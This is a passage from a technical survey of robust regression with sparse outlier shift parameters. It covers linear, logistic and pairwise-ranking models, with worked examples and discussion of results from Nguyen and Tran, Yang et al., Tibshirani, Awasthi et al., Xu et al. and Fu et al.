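The constants are too large for the bounds to serve as error estimates. For standard normal covariates, Nguyen and Tran's constant is 384. With 100 outliers in 10,000 observations, their outlier term alone is 117σ, although the rate suggests about 0.1σ. Dalalyan and Thompson call their own constants too large "for being of any practical relevance". With their published values for normal covariates, the simplified form of their theorem applies to 100 outliers and 100 covariates only when n exceeds 40 million. Their simulation with 1,000 observations suggests that the method works far outside that range.

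Bellec offers a way to get an actual number, by estimating the error from the residuals. Let ψ be the vector of residuals after Huber's cutoff, n̂ the number of observations with no fitted shift, and ŝ the number of non-zero fitted coefficients. For uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, the estimate of ‖β̂ − β‖² is

[‖ψ‖²(2ŝ − d) + ‖Xᵀψ‖²]/(n̂ − ŝ)².

For ordinary least squares on clean data, Xᵀψ is zero and ŝ = d, so the formula reduces to roughly σ²d/(n − d), the textbook value. The formula's relative error shrinks like 1/√n even when d and n are of similar size. The formula requires normal covariates with a known covariance matrix, noise and corruption that do not depend on the covariates, and few enough outliers, so it would not detect corruption chosen by an adversary who has seen X.

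### Corrupted covariates

If the adversary can also change the covariates, a single observation can make the ℓ1 estimator fail. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, prove this for practically every method that combines a convex loss with a convex penalty. Their adversary picks a coefficient vector that assigns the values in β to the wrong covariates, then adds one observation that fits this vector perfectly and β very badly.

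Suppose there are two covariates, the true coefficients are (1, 0) and the decoy is (0, 1). The adversary adds an observation with covariates (0, 1,000,000) and response 1,000,000. Any fit that uses only the first covariate misses this response by a million, which adds about 1,000,000λ to Huber's loss. The decoy fits it exactly, and its loss on 10,000 clean observations with standard normal covariates and noise is at most about 14,000λ. The penalty is the same for both vectors, so the decoy has the lower total. If the clean data set were larger, the adversary could use a larger number. The theorem concerns finding the right covariates rather than the size of the error, but the mechanism is the same as for the wrong observation at x = 100 in the previous section.

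Chen and colleagues tested two defences against extreme covariates in simulations with 1,600 clean observations, 4,000 covariates and 10 non-zero coefficients. They either scaled down the largest covariate values before running the ℓ1 estimator or discarded the observations that contained most of them. Neither helped much, because their adversary did not rely on extreme values alone. Beyond about 4% outliers, the estimator returned coefficients close to zero.

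For each covariate, their alternative multiplies every response by that covariate's value, drops the o largest products in absolute value, and adds up the rest. It then keeps the s covariates with the largest totals. This finds the right covariates with up to about n/(√s log d) corrupted observations. However, its error bound grows with the norm of β, so large coefficients make the estimate worse even without noise.

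Dalalyan and Thompson sketch what their estimator could achieve after extreme covariates are removed. The incoherence constant b₂ rises from about 1/√n to about √(o/n), and the outlier term becomes o^1.5/n, provided s·o + o² is well below n. With 20 outliers in 10,000 observations, the outlier term is 0.009 instead of 0.002. With 100 outliers, o² equals n, so the argument fails.

Other recent methods clean the covariates more thoroughly, and they need more data or accept a larger error:

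- *Sparse Linear Regression when Noises and Covariates are Heavy-Tailed and Contaminated* (2024) combines the ℓ1-penalised Huber loss with truncated covariates and a robust form of principal component analysis. The outlier term is √(o/n) again, and n must be at least of order s².
- Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, get the error down to order σε for a fraction ε of corrupted observations. They need about s² log d/ε² observations, independent standard normal covariates, and coefficients that are not large compared with the noise. For s = 5, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is over a million observations before constants and further logarithms.
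- Liu and Novikov (2024), in *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, allow correlated covariates. They filter the covariates, then minimise a weighted Huber loss with an ℓ1 penalty, and reach an error below order √ε from about s⁴/ε³ observations.

Some of these extra observations may be necessary. *RobustLDS* (2026) cites a result that, under Huber contamination, algorithms that use the data only through averages need at least on the order of d² observations to reach an error of √ε. However, when the covariates are standard normal, a known almost linear-time method needs only about d/ε².

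### Outliers that ignore the covariates

The floor of o/n assumes an adversary who can adapt the corruption to the data. Many real faults are less targeted. A broken sensor, for instance, may report nonsense regardless of what it was supposed to measure. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020) study this case in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*. In their model, the error vector is fixed before the covariates are drawn from a standard normal distribution. A fraction α of the errors are at most 1 in absolute value, and the others can take any value.

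They show that Huber's estimate with a cutoff of 2 then has a squared error of order d/(α²n), as soon as n exceeds a constant times d/α². This is the best possible rate. The error goes to zero as n grows, even if 90% of the responses are corrupt. With d = 10 and a million observations, of which only a tenth are good, d/(α²n) is 0.001. Against an adaptive adversary, even 50% corruption would be too much, because the corrupted half could fit a different β as well as the clean half fits the true one.

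A simpler algorithm from the same work shows why such outliers do so little harm. It estimates each coefficient β_j by the median of the ratios y_i/x_ij. A corrupted response of 1,000 gives a huge ratio, but the sign of x_ij is random, so the ratio is equally likely to be positive or negative. Outliers on the two sides therefore balance, and the median stays near β_j. The effects of outliers on Huber's estimate cancel in the same way. The outliers still reduce the information in the data, because only observations with small residuals contribute to the curvature of the loss near the true β. If these observations make up a fraction α of the data, the curvature is multiplied by about α and the squared error by 1/α².

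The cancellation depends on covariates that change sign. An intercept has a covariate of 1 in every observation, so fixed errors of +10 all shift its estimate in the same direction. For general X, d'Orsi and colleagues therefore require the errors to be random and symmetric around zero. They also require a form of incoherence they call spreadness, which means that no change in β may have its effect concentrated on a small set of observations. Specifically, within any set of at most a constant times d/α² observations, the vector of changes in fitted values may have at most 90% of the length of the full vector. They prove that some condition of this kind is necessary, because without it there may be no method that can recover β.

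Nguyen and Tran had found something similar for the ℓ1 estimator. For normal covariates and fixed shifts, it can identify the correct signs of all coefficients and all shifts even when the corrupted fraction is close to 1, though this requires more observations by a factor of log n. In their simulations, half of the responses, chosen at random, were corrupted by random amounts, and the estimator still succeeded once n was large enough.

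Whether outliers depend on the covariates therefore matters more than their number or size. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) makes the same point for economic data, calling outliers "endogenous" when they are related to the covariates. In its simulations, the ℓ1 estimator performs well when the outliers are independent of the covariates. When they are not, soft thresholding leaves part of each outlier in the fit, which can bias the coefficients.

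## The outlier term when answers are yes or no

In linear regression, a wrong response can be off by any amount, but a wrong yes-or-no answer is always the opposite of the right one. The shift δ can therefore either correct the recorded answer or change the score difference that makes one answer more probable than the other. With squared error the choice makes no difference, because (y − δ) − x·β = y − (x·β + δ). For yes-or-no answers, the two choices give different estimators with different guarantees.

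### On the score or on the answer

Yang, Tewari and Ravikumar (2013), in *On Robust Estimation of High Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, analysed both choices. Generalised linear models include linear regression, logistic regression and Poisson regression, which is for counts. In all of them the response y depends on the covariates only through the linear predictor x·β. Apart from a factor that involves y alone, the likelihood has the form

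exp(y(x·β) − A(x·β)),

where A makes the probabilities add up to one. In logistic regression, y is 0 or 1 and A(t) = log(1 + e^t).

The predictor version replaces x·β with x·β + δ. A shift of −5 lowers a predicted probability of 99.3% to 50%. The objective stays convex because the likelihood depends on β and δ only through this sum. The response version assumes that y − δ follows the model, so a flipped label has a shift of 1 or −1. Its likelihood contains the product of δ and x·β, which makes the objective non-convex.

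For the predictor version, Yang and colleagues prove that

‖β̂ − β‖ + ‖δ̂ − δ‖/√n ≤ C(√(s log d) + √(o log n))/n^(1/2 − c/√(log n)),

where s is again the number of non-zero coefficients, and C and c are constants. Apart from the odd exponent, this is the √(o/n) rate of Nguyen and Tran for linear regression. The exponent multiplies the bound by e^(c√(log n)), which for c = 1 is 21 at n = 10,000 and 41 at a million. The curvature of the logistic loss would explain a factor of this kind. Among 10,000 linear predictors drawn from a standard normal distribution, the largest is typically about 3.9, and the curvature there is about 13 times smaller than at zero. The bound for the response version has the same order.

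The two versions differ more in what they assume:

| | Shift on the predictor | Shift on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Convex | Non-convex |
| True coefficients | ‖β‖ ≤ a | ‖β‖ ≤ a |
| True shifts | ‖δ‖ ≤ b | ‖δ‖ ≤ b√n |
| Constraints on the fit | ‖β̂‖ ≤ a, ‖δ̂‖ ≤ b | ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ a√s, ‖δ̂‖₁ ≤ b√(on) |
| Covariates | Normal, with bounded variances | Sub-Gaussian (tails no heavier than normal) |
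| Observations | No separate condition | n at least a constant times max(s, o) log d |

Here a and b are constants that cannot grow with n. The predictor version also requires the curvature of A to fall no faster than exponentially, which holds for logistic regression.

The bound on ‖δ‖ in the predictor version is very restrictive because it limits the combined size of all the shifts. If b is 10, one label may have a shift of 10, but 100 labels with equal shifts may have only 1 each. A shift of 1 moves a probability of 50% to 73%, which is too small a change to count as much corruption. In the response version, the corresponding bound does not restrict yes-or-no answers at all, since o flips have a combined norm of √o, which is never more than √n.

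The response version has a different weakness. To get their guarantee, Yang and colleagues replace part of the likelihood with a quadratic, so that one observation contributes

½(y − δ)² − (y − δ)(x·β) + A(x·β) + λ|δ|.

In logistic regression, this objective has no minimum. Suppose y = 1 and λ = 1, and choose the shift δ so that y − δ = x·β. The observation then contributes about −31 when x·β is 10 and −161 when it is 20. Only the constraints stop the coefficients from growing without limit, and setting them requires some idea of s and o. Yang and colleagues prove that projected gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps and moves back inside the constraints after each one, gets as close to the best solution as the statistical error allows. This requires more than a constant times (s + o)² log d observations. For s = 5, d = 100 and o = 100, that is about 50,000 times the constant.

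Both versions did well in simulations with 196 covariates, 14 of them relevant, and up to 4,000 observations. Yang and colleagues flipped the labels of the observations with the largest linear predictors, since those flips are the most misleading. Even with 10% of the labels flipped, the error in β was close to that of a fit to clean labels and far below that of ordinary ℓ1-penalised logistic regression. These simulations were well outside the range that the predictor theorem comfortably covers. The linear predictors had a standard deviation of about 9.4, so the top tenth exceeded 12, and 400 shifts of 12 form a vector of length 240.

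### What is left of the logistic loss

Minimising over the shifts in linear regression gave Huber's loss. We can do the same for the predictor version of logistic regression. Let the margin m be x·β when the label is 1 and −x·β when it is 0, and give δ the matching sign, so that a positive shift always makes the recorded label more probable. Each observation then contributes

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

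A negative shift raises both terms, so the best shift is zero or positive. Raising δ by a small amount lowers the first term at the rate 1 − σ(m + δ) and raises the second at the rate λ. If 1 − σ(m) is at most λ, the shift is not worth its price and stays at zero. Otherwise δ grows until the two rates are equal, which happens when m + δ reaches

τ = log((1 − λ)/λ).

The best shift is therefore τ − m for margins below τ and zero for the rest. Substituting it back gives the loss

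−log σ(m) if m ≥ τ, and −log(1 − λ) + λ(τ − m) if m < τ.

This is the ordinary logistic loss above τ and a straight line of slope −λ below it. The two pieces have the same value and slope at τ. If λ is 1 or more, every shift is zero, because the slope of the logistic loss is always smaller than 1 in absolute value. *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency* (2012) describes the same effect for margin-based losses in general, where the extra parameters make the loss linear on the negative side.

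| λ | τ | Labels that get a shift | Shift at m = −5 | Loss at m = −5 (5.01 without shifts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | Those with fitted probability below 90% | 7.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Those with fitted probability below 50% | 5.00 | 3.19 |
| 0.75 | −1.10 | Those with fitted probability below 25% | 3.90 | 4.31 |

For any λ below one half, τ is positive, so even comparisons that the model agrees with get shifts. At λ = 0.1, a label with margin 2 gets a shift of 0.2. If two items truly differ by 2, every comparison between them has a non-zero shift at this λ, whichever way the label went. In linear regression, we could treat observations with non-zero shifts as suspected outliers, but here that makes sense only if λ is at least one half or if we also consider the size of the shifts.

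The penalty also adds less robustness here than in linear regression, where it limits an otherwise unlimited influence to λ. The logistic loss already limits a label's influence to 1, and the penalty lowers that limit to λ. At λ = 0.1, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has about a tenth of its former influence.

A label that contradicts the model's prediction never has less influence on the fit than one that matches it, because the capped loss is convex and its slope cannot shrink as the margin becomes more negative. At λ = 0.1, labels with margins −8 and 2 pull equally hard. Under the ordinary logistic loss, the first pulls about eight times as hard as the second, so the penalty does help, but no positive λ removes the influence of a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction.

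Limiting the slope to λ is the same as clipping each example's gradient with respect to the logit, the log-odds that the model assigns, and is closely related to gradient clipping in deep learning. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) points out that outliers still influence the fit under this clipping, whereas clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probability flattens the loss for extreme examples. According to *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), Menon and colleagues showed in 2020 that gradient clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to wrong labels.

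The cap at 1 also changes the meaning of Yang and colleagues' theorem for the predictor version. In the proof for linear regression, λ was twice the largest noise value. In logistic regression the noise is the gap between the label and its probability, and the largest gap exceeds one half as soon as one uncorrupted label is the less likely of the two. Twice that gap is more than 1, which sets all the shifts to zero. The theorem's penalty per observation is a constant times √(log n), which also exceeds 1 once n is large enough. The estimator is then ordinary ℓ1-penalised logistic regression with a bound on β. The theorem can still hold, because shifts with a bounded total length have little effect on the fit. With few, well-spread covariates, they move the maximum likelihood fit by only about 1/√n. But the theorem gives no evidence that estimating the shifts helps. In their tests on real data,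 Yang and colleagues chose λ on a separate validation set instead.

### The price on clean data

Huber's loss causes no systematic error when the noise is symmetric, because it caps positive and negative residuals equally. Yes-or-no answers have asymmetric noise. If the better item wins 88% of the time, maximum likelihood balances many small pulls from the expected results against a few large pulls from the upsets. Capping the slope of the loss weakens the upsets' pull more, so the fitted difference becomes too large.

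We can calculate the effect exactly for a single pair of items. Let p > ½ be the share of labels that favor the better item, and let t be the fitted difference. If the cap applies to the upsets but not to the expected results, the two groups of labels balance when p(1 − σ(t)) = (1 − p)λ. For a true difference of 2 and unlimited clean data, the fitted difference is 2.18 at λ = 0.75, 2.62 at λ = 0.5 and 4.29 at λ = 0.1.

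The fit is least accurate for close contests. At λ = 0.1, labels that split 51 to 49 give a fitted difference of 2.24, which corresponds to a 90% chance of winning instead of 51%. If the labels split evenly, every difference between −2.2 and 2.2 has the same total loss, so the data do not determine the fitted difference. With λ = 0.75, differences of up to 1.10 are estimated correctly.

With a small λ, the fit therefore shows which item is better but not by how much. Shared parameters or a penalty on β can limit the inflation. Classification accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it depends only on the sign of the difference.

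### Shift parameters in practice

Tibshirani (2013) fitted exactly this estimator in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, and Tibshirani and Manning (2014) published a shorter account under the same title. Bukharin and colleagues later put the same kind of shift into a reward model. As in linear regression, standard software can fit the shifts as extra coefficients, and prediction then uses only β.

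Tibshirani's first simulations had 500 training examples and 10 covariates drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, all with coefficient 2. With clean labels, standard and robust logistic regression were equally accurate (96.6%), and almost all shifts were zero. When 30% of the negative labels were flipped to positive, the standard version was right on 80.4% of the test examples and the robust version on 84.2%. With 10% flipped, the difference was within the margin of error. Normally distributed covariates reduced the gain by up to one percentage point. Tibshirani attributes this to more of the mislabeled examples lying near the boundary between the classes, where they affect standard logistic regression less.

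A second test used gene measurements from 62 tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. Biologists suspect that nine of them are mislabelled. The robust fit gave non-zero shifts to seven samples, all among the nine, and each shift had the right sign.

The task in the two largest experiments, which concerned names in text, was to decide whether a word refers to a person. The F1 score used below combines precision (the fraction of flagged words that refer to people) with recall (the fraction of words referring to people that the model flags).

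- One crowd worker of average reliability had labelled about 224,000 words from Wikipedia. With λ = 0.1, the robust model raised the F1 score from 81.2 to 83.2, almost entirely by finding more of the people: recall rose from 85.9% to 90.5%.
- A rule-based program had labelled about 88,000 words from news articles and missed 37% of the people. The gain was smaller, from 77.1 to 78.1. Programs tend to repeat the same mistake on similar words, and such mistakes support each other.

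In the second experiment, cross-validation first chose a λ so large that nearly all the shifts were zero. Tibshirani then lowered λ to 0.01, where the share of non-zero shifts roughly matched the known error rate of about 4%. At that value τ is 4.6, so a word gets a shift whenever its label has a fitted probability below 99%. The share of shifts could match the error rate only because the model gave nearly every word's label a probability above that threshold. On preference data, where honest opinions often split 60 to 40, the same λ would give almost every comparison a shift.

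Tibshirani also compared the method with two other methods in simulations. One discards examples whose nearest neighbours have a different label. The other, by Bootkrajang and Kabán, estimates a flip probability for each class. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Errors in the training labels | Standard | Neighbour filter | Flip probabilities | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of negatives flipped at random | 79.6 | 87.0 | 87.1 | 81.1 |
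| The same, with normal covariates | 79.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 80.6 |
| All negatives in one region flipped | 87.1 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| 30% of negatives flipped, labels not quite logistic | 86.0 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 94.1 |

When flips are random and the model is right, the shifts recover only a small part of the loss, and a method built for random flips does far better. The shifts did slightly better than the other methods when the errors were concentrated in one region, where the neighbour filter was useless because the wrong labels surrounded each other. On the Wikipedia data, the flip-probability model estimated that no labels were flipped and so gained nothing, while the neighbour filter scored 83.0, almost the same as the shifts. These results all measure classification, so they do not test whether the fitted probabilities are right.

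### Trimming the likelihood

In linear regression, a fixed penalty per shift removed the influence that large outliers otherwise keep. The same penalty has a more drastic effect with the logistic loss. No finite shift brings −log σ(m + δ) to zero, and the penalty does not grow with the size of the shift, so the best nonzero shift is infinite, which amounts to deleting the observation. *Gaining Outlier Resistance with Progressive Quantiles* (She, Wang and Shen, 2021) develops this link between outlier parameters and trimming for arbitrary loss functions. It also proves the best possible error rates for estimates that need not be even local optima of the non-convex objective.

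Trimming sets the number of deletions instead of their price. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analyse a simple version that practitioners already used. Let ε = o/n be the corrupted fraction. The algorithm first drops the εn responses with the largest absolute values, which matters for counts but not for yes-or-no answers. It starts from β = 0 and then repeats two steps:

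1. Keep the (1 − 2ε)n observations with the highest likelihood under the current β.
2. Refit β to them by maximum likelihood, with ‖β‖ at most R.

The procedure stops when the average loss improves by less than ε². With 10,000 labels and ε = 1%, each fit uses 9,800 of them. At β = 0 every label has probability one half, so the first selection is arbitrary, and only later rounds can use a fitted β to choose which labels to keep.

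For logistic regression, Awasthi and colleagues prove that the error in β is at most of order ε log(1/ε), given at least a constant times d/ε² observations. No method can do better than order ε, so this bound is optimal up to the logarithm. At ε = 1%, ε log(1/ε) is 0.046, while √(o/n) is 0.1. The bound holds even if the adversary looks at all the data before choosing which labels to change.

The proof works even if the algorithm doesn't find the best possible subset. The algorithm stops only where the slope of the loss towards the true β is small, since otherwise another step would have improved the fit. At such a point, the clean observations contribute a slope towards the true β that is proportional to the estimate's error. The remaining corrupted observations can contribute only a limited slope in the opposite direction, because together they fit the current estimate at least as well as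 the clean observations that the algorithm dropped. Otherwise, it would have dropped the corrupted ones instead. Setting the two contributions equal gives the error rate.

Trimming also removes genuine upsets, but the resulting error is limited. If the labels are clean, a pair's true difference is 2, and the algorithm deletes 2% of the labels, all of them upsets, then the fitted difference becomes 2.18. This is much closer to the true value than the 4.29 from a cap at λ = 0.1. The error from trimming also shrinks as ε decreases.

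The guarantee has its own conditions:

- ε must be below some small constant, and the algorithm needs to know it.
- The length of the true β must be at most R, a constant. The clean observations pull the estimate back only if the loss has curvature, and the curvature of the logistic loss vanishes as the linear predictors grow. The constant hidden in the rate therefore depends on R.
- The covariates must be independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution. If the adversary can also change the covariates, Awasthi and colleagues filter them first and get the same rate, but they then need to know the covariance matrix.

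There is no condition on the size of the shifts, because a label can only be right or wrong.

The condition on the covariates is the hardest to meet with comparisons. If an item appears in 150 of 10,000 comparisons, its covariate, rescaled to variance 1, is about 8 or −8 in those 150 and zero in the rest. Under the tail bound that Awasthi and colleagues assume, a value of 8 would have a probability below e^(−64), so it should practically never occur.

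## Sparse outliers in ranking data

A wrong comparison is visible only if it contradicts others. If we have compared only A with B and B with C, the results cannot contradict each other, even if both are wrong. If we also compare C with A, the three results can disagree. The number of wrong comparisons a sparse-outlier estimator can find therefore depends on which pairs of items people have compared.

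### Scores and cycles

Suppose each comparison produces a number y_ij that measures how strongly somebody prefers item i to item j, so that y_ji = −y_ij. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, treat the items as the nodes of a graph and the comparisons as its edges. They choose the scores that minimise

Σ (y_ij − (r_i − r_j))².

Fitting item scores to pairwise comparisons by ordinary least squares requires solving one system of linear equations, even if most pairs are missing. If the data contain every pair once, an item's score is the sum of the preferences for it over each of the others, divided by the number of items. This score is a version of the Borda count from voting theory.

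Score differences add up to zero around a loop, because (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. If the data around a loop add up to anything else, no scores can fit them exactly. Jiang and colleagues split the data into a gradient part (the fitted score differences) and a cyclic part (the residuals). They divide the cyclic part into inconsistencies within triangles (the curl) and those that appear only around longer loops (the harmonic part). When most of the inconsistency is in triangles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the broad order may still be sound. For example, people may have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza but still rank caviar above all three.

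Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, give each comparison its own shift and minimise

½ Σ (y_ij − (r_i − r_j) − δ_ij)² + λ Σ |δ_ij|.

As in ordinary regression, this gives the same scores as Huber's loss. But the graph makes it easier to see where the information about the shifts comes from. For any given shifts, the best scores are the least-squares fit to y − δ. Let H be the matrix that turns data into least-squares fitted values. Substituting the best scores into the objective leaves

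½‖(I − H)(y − δ)‖² + λ Σ |δ_ij|.

The matrix I − H removes the gradient part and keeps the cyclic part. This eliminates the scores and leaves a lasso problem of finding a few shifts whose cyclic part matches that of the data. An ordinary least-squares fit to the corrected data then gives the scores.

With n comparisons of k items in a connected graph, the cyclic part has n − k + 1 dimensions, or n − d, where d = k − 1 is the number of free parameters. These n − d numbers contain all the information in the data about the n shifts.

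### Locating one bad comparison

A triangle has three comparisons but only two free scores, so the only check on the data is their sum around the triangle. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0 and there is no noise. The correct data are y_AB = 1, y_BC = 1 and y_AC = 2, but somebody records y_AC as −1, a shift of −3. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the data add up to 3 instead of 0, so at least one comparison must be wrong. A shift of 3 in y_AB or in y_BC would explain the data equally well. All three explanations have the same ℓ1 penalty, so no value of λ favors one over the others. Least squares gives all three items the same score and each comparison a residual of size 1.

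A fourth item solves the problem. Let A, B, C and D have scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and suppose we have compared all six pairs. The correct value of y_AD is 3, but the record says −1, a shift of −4. There are four triangles:

| Triangle | Sum around the loop |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 |
| B, C, D | 0 |
| A, B, D | 4 |
| A, C, D | 4 |

The two inconsistent triangles share only the comparison of A with D. We could also explain the data by lowering A's score by 4 and treating the comparisons of A with B and with C as outliers, but this takes two shifts of 4 instead of one, so the ℓ1 penalty rules it out.

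Least squares alone ties A with B and C with D. It leaves a residual of size 2 on the bad comparison, residuals of size 1 on the four comparisons that share one item with it, and none on B against C. The bad comparison receives a shift once λ falls below 2, and no other comparison receives one as λ decreases further. At λ = 0.5 its shift is −3 and the fitted scores are 1.25, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.25. The order is right, but the usual ℓ1 bias leaves A and D too close together. Refitting without the bad comparison gives the exact scores.

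Because of this bias, and because computing the lasso for every value of λ takes a lot of computation, researchers developed several alternatives for large datasets. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (2014), which studies how viewers rate video and images, alternates between removing suspected outliers and refitting by least squares. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) replaces the ℓ1 penalty with a non-convex formulation. Xu and colleagues use linearised Bregman iteration, which combines small gradient steps with soft thresholding and stops early. It runs once instead of once for each λ, and its shifts are less biased. They prove that both this method and the lasso find the outliers if the outliers are large enough and the compared pairs are chosen at random.

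People often name only a winner, and analysts record the label as 1 or −1. A wrong label is then easy to find only if the two items are far apart in the ranking. Suppose ten items have a clear order and we have compared every pair once. Reversing the result between first and last place creates eight inconsistent triangles, one for each item between them, but reversing the result between neighbours creates none, because the results still form a consistent ranking.

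These labels fit the linear model poorly even when they are all correct. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the labels around the loop add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, whereas differences in scores would add up to 0. With ten items in perfect order, neighbours have fitted differences of only 0.2, so their correct labels have residuals of 0.8. With any λ below 0.8, the estimator would assign shifts to these correct labels.

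Honest preferences can also be cyclic. Jiang and colleagues point out that majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

### An item with few comparisons

The number of wrong comparisons the estimator can tolerate depends on how they are spread over the graph. In the limit as λ shrinks, minimising Huber's loss amounts to minimising the sum of absolute residuals. Without noise, this recovers the scores if, for every division of the items into two groups, fewer than half of the comparisons between the groups are wrong.

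This is because raising the true scores of one group by t changes every comparison between the groups by t. The residuals of the correct comparisons grow from zero to t, and those of the wrong ones shrink by at most t, so the total rises if the correct comparisons outnumber the wrong ones. Any other change in the scores is a combination of such moves on nested groups, and the same argument applies to each. If the wrong comparisons outnumber the correct ones in some division and agree with each other, a different set of scores fits the data better. One of A's two comparisons was wrong in the triangle, which is exactly half, and one of three was wrong with four items.

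The weakest division usually separates one rarely compared item from all the others. Suppose an item appears in 20 of 100,000 comparisons and an adversary controls those 20. The overall error rate is 0.02%, but the adversary can place the item anywhere in the ranking.

This damage has a lower bound that holds for every estimator, by an argument similar to the one for the centre of a normal distribution. Suppose that the item's true score is either 2 above or 2 below those of all the items it was compared with. In the first case, the adversary replaces the 20 labels with labels drawn as if the second case were true, and in the second case it does nothing. The data then have the same distribution in both cases, so no estimator can tell them apart. The score differences in the two cases are 4 apart, so in at least one case the estimator's average squared error on these 20 comparisons is at least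 4. Averaged over all 100,000 comparisons, the error is at least 4 × 20/100,000 = 0.0008, or 4o/n.

In linear regression with well-spread covariates, outliers contribute only on the order of (o/n)² to the squared error, which would be 0.00000004 here. This result does not carry over because comparison data can violate incoherence, the condition that corrupting a small set of observations cannot have the same effect as changing the parameters of interest. Changing this item's score changes the fitted values of only 20 comparisons, and equal shifts in those 20 comparisons can reproduce the change exactly.

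The average is only 0.0008 even though one item is completely misplaced. The total grows in proportion to o as long as there are enough rarely compared items. With 50 such items and 1,000 wrong labels, it reaches 0.04, compared with a clean-data rate d/n of about 0.01 for 1,000 items.

Wrong labels do less damage when each item has more comparisons. If 100,000 comparisons involve only 100 items equally often, each item appears in 2,000 of them. Twenty wrong labels on one item are then 1% of its data and move its score by an amount of order 0.01. The squared error averaged over all comparisons is about 0.000002, up to constant factors.

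### Sharing information through features

Many preference datasets are very sparse. If every prompt comes with two responses that appear nowhere else, n comparisons involve 2n responses, and the comparison graph consists of n separate pairs. This graph has no cycles, so a model that gives each response its own free score can fit every label exactly, right or wrong. Labels can contradict each other only if the scores of different responses depend on shared parameters.

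*Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (Fu, Hospedales and colleagues, 2015) ranks images and videos by replacing the free scores with a linear function of measured features, r_i = β·φ_i, where φ_i is the list of features of item i. The shifts and the ℓ1 penalty stay the same. With n comparisons and d features, the part of the data that carries information about the shifts has n − d dimensions. With free scores, d is replaced by the number of items minus one. In one experiment with 600 comparisons of 300 images, using features raised the number of dimensions from 301 to 546.

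The gain disappears if there are as many features as comparisons, because a linear function can then fit almost any labels. Fu and colleagues therefore reduced the number of features before searching for outliers, from 932 to 150 in their image dataset. They also lowered λ gradually from a very large value instead of choosing a single one, noted the order in which comparisons received shifts, discarded a fixed percentage of comparisons, starting with the earliest, and refitted β to the rest. When they chose λ with two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, they found no meaningful outliers in their tests. They argue that cross-validation did not suit the problem because every held-out comparison has its own shift, which cannot be determined from the training data.

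The usual alternative is majority voting, which asks several people about each pair and keeps the more common answer. Fu and colleagues illustrate its weakness with five images whose correct order is A < B < C < D < E. Three people judge each neighbouring pair, and three judge A against E. The majority is correct, two to one, on every neighbouring pair, but two of the three people who compare A with E wrongly prefer A. Majority voting therefore produces the cycle A < B < C < D < E < A.

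According to Fu and colleagues, a global fit finds the error, but the votes alone are not enough to locate it. Each image beats the previous one by two to one all the way around the loop, so the votes are symmetric, as they were in the triangle. Locating the error requires features or more comparisons across the loop, such as B against D.

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues predicted which images people find interesting. The dataset had 2,222 images and 16,000 comparisons, and for a typical pair about 20% of the answers went against the majority. They trained on 1,000 randomly chosen images, tested on the other 1,222, and repeated this ten times. With 20% of the comparisons removed, their method ordered the test images more accurately than majority voting, the shift estimator without features, or a fit to all the data. The fit to all the data did about as well as majority voting,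 which discards correct answers whenever they are outnumbered. Accuracy kept improving until they had removed about 55% of the comparisons, well above any plausible error rate. Many of the removed answers were probably honest judgments of images that were about equally interesting.

A test on people's ages in photographs allowed a more direct check because the correct answers are known. To make the errors realistic, Fu and colleagues collected 4,000 age comparisons from 20 careful volunteers and measured how often the volunteers were wrong at each age difference. The researchers then generated errors with the same pattern, which made about 10% of the labels wrong, and added random answers to raise the error rate to about 25%.

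- With 300 training images and 600 comparisons, the version with features and the version without did almost equally well at 10% errors, and both came fairly close to a model trained on the true ages. At 25% errors, the version with features was clearly better.
- At 25% errors, accuracy peaked when they removed about 25% of the comparisons and changed little up to 50%.
- With 2,000 comparisons and 25% removed, the method still worked when 35% of the labels were wrong.
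- The method tended to remove wrong labels between people of very different ages first.

These results are better than the worst-case theory suggests, but the errors were much easier to handle than the worst case. Random answers do not favour any particular image, and honest mistakes occur mainly between people of similar age, where they do little damage. Fu and colleagues did not test errors that all push the same image in one direction.

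In two datasets, one of famous faces and one of outdoor scenes, most of the roughly 240 training images appeared in only one or two compared pairs for each attribute, such as "smiling". The version with features was again the most accurate, especially after Fu and colleagues added 150 random comparisons per attribute. Its advantage over the version without features was small on a set of advertising videos, which had thousands of comparisons among 20 training videos, as expected from the dimension count.

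### Corruption by pair and by rater

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) assumes that corruption changes a few entries in the table of win probabilities for all pairs of responses. In the Bradley-Terry model, converting these probabilities to log-odds gives a table whose entry in row i and column j is r_i − r_j, the difference between the two responses' scores. Every row is therefore a constant minus the same list of scores, so the table has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows. Corruption usually raises the rank. Robust principal component analysis, an existing method, splits the observed table into a low-rank part, which gives the ranking, and a sparse part, which shows which pairs were corrupted.

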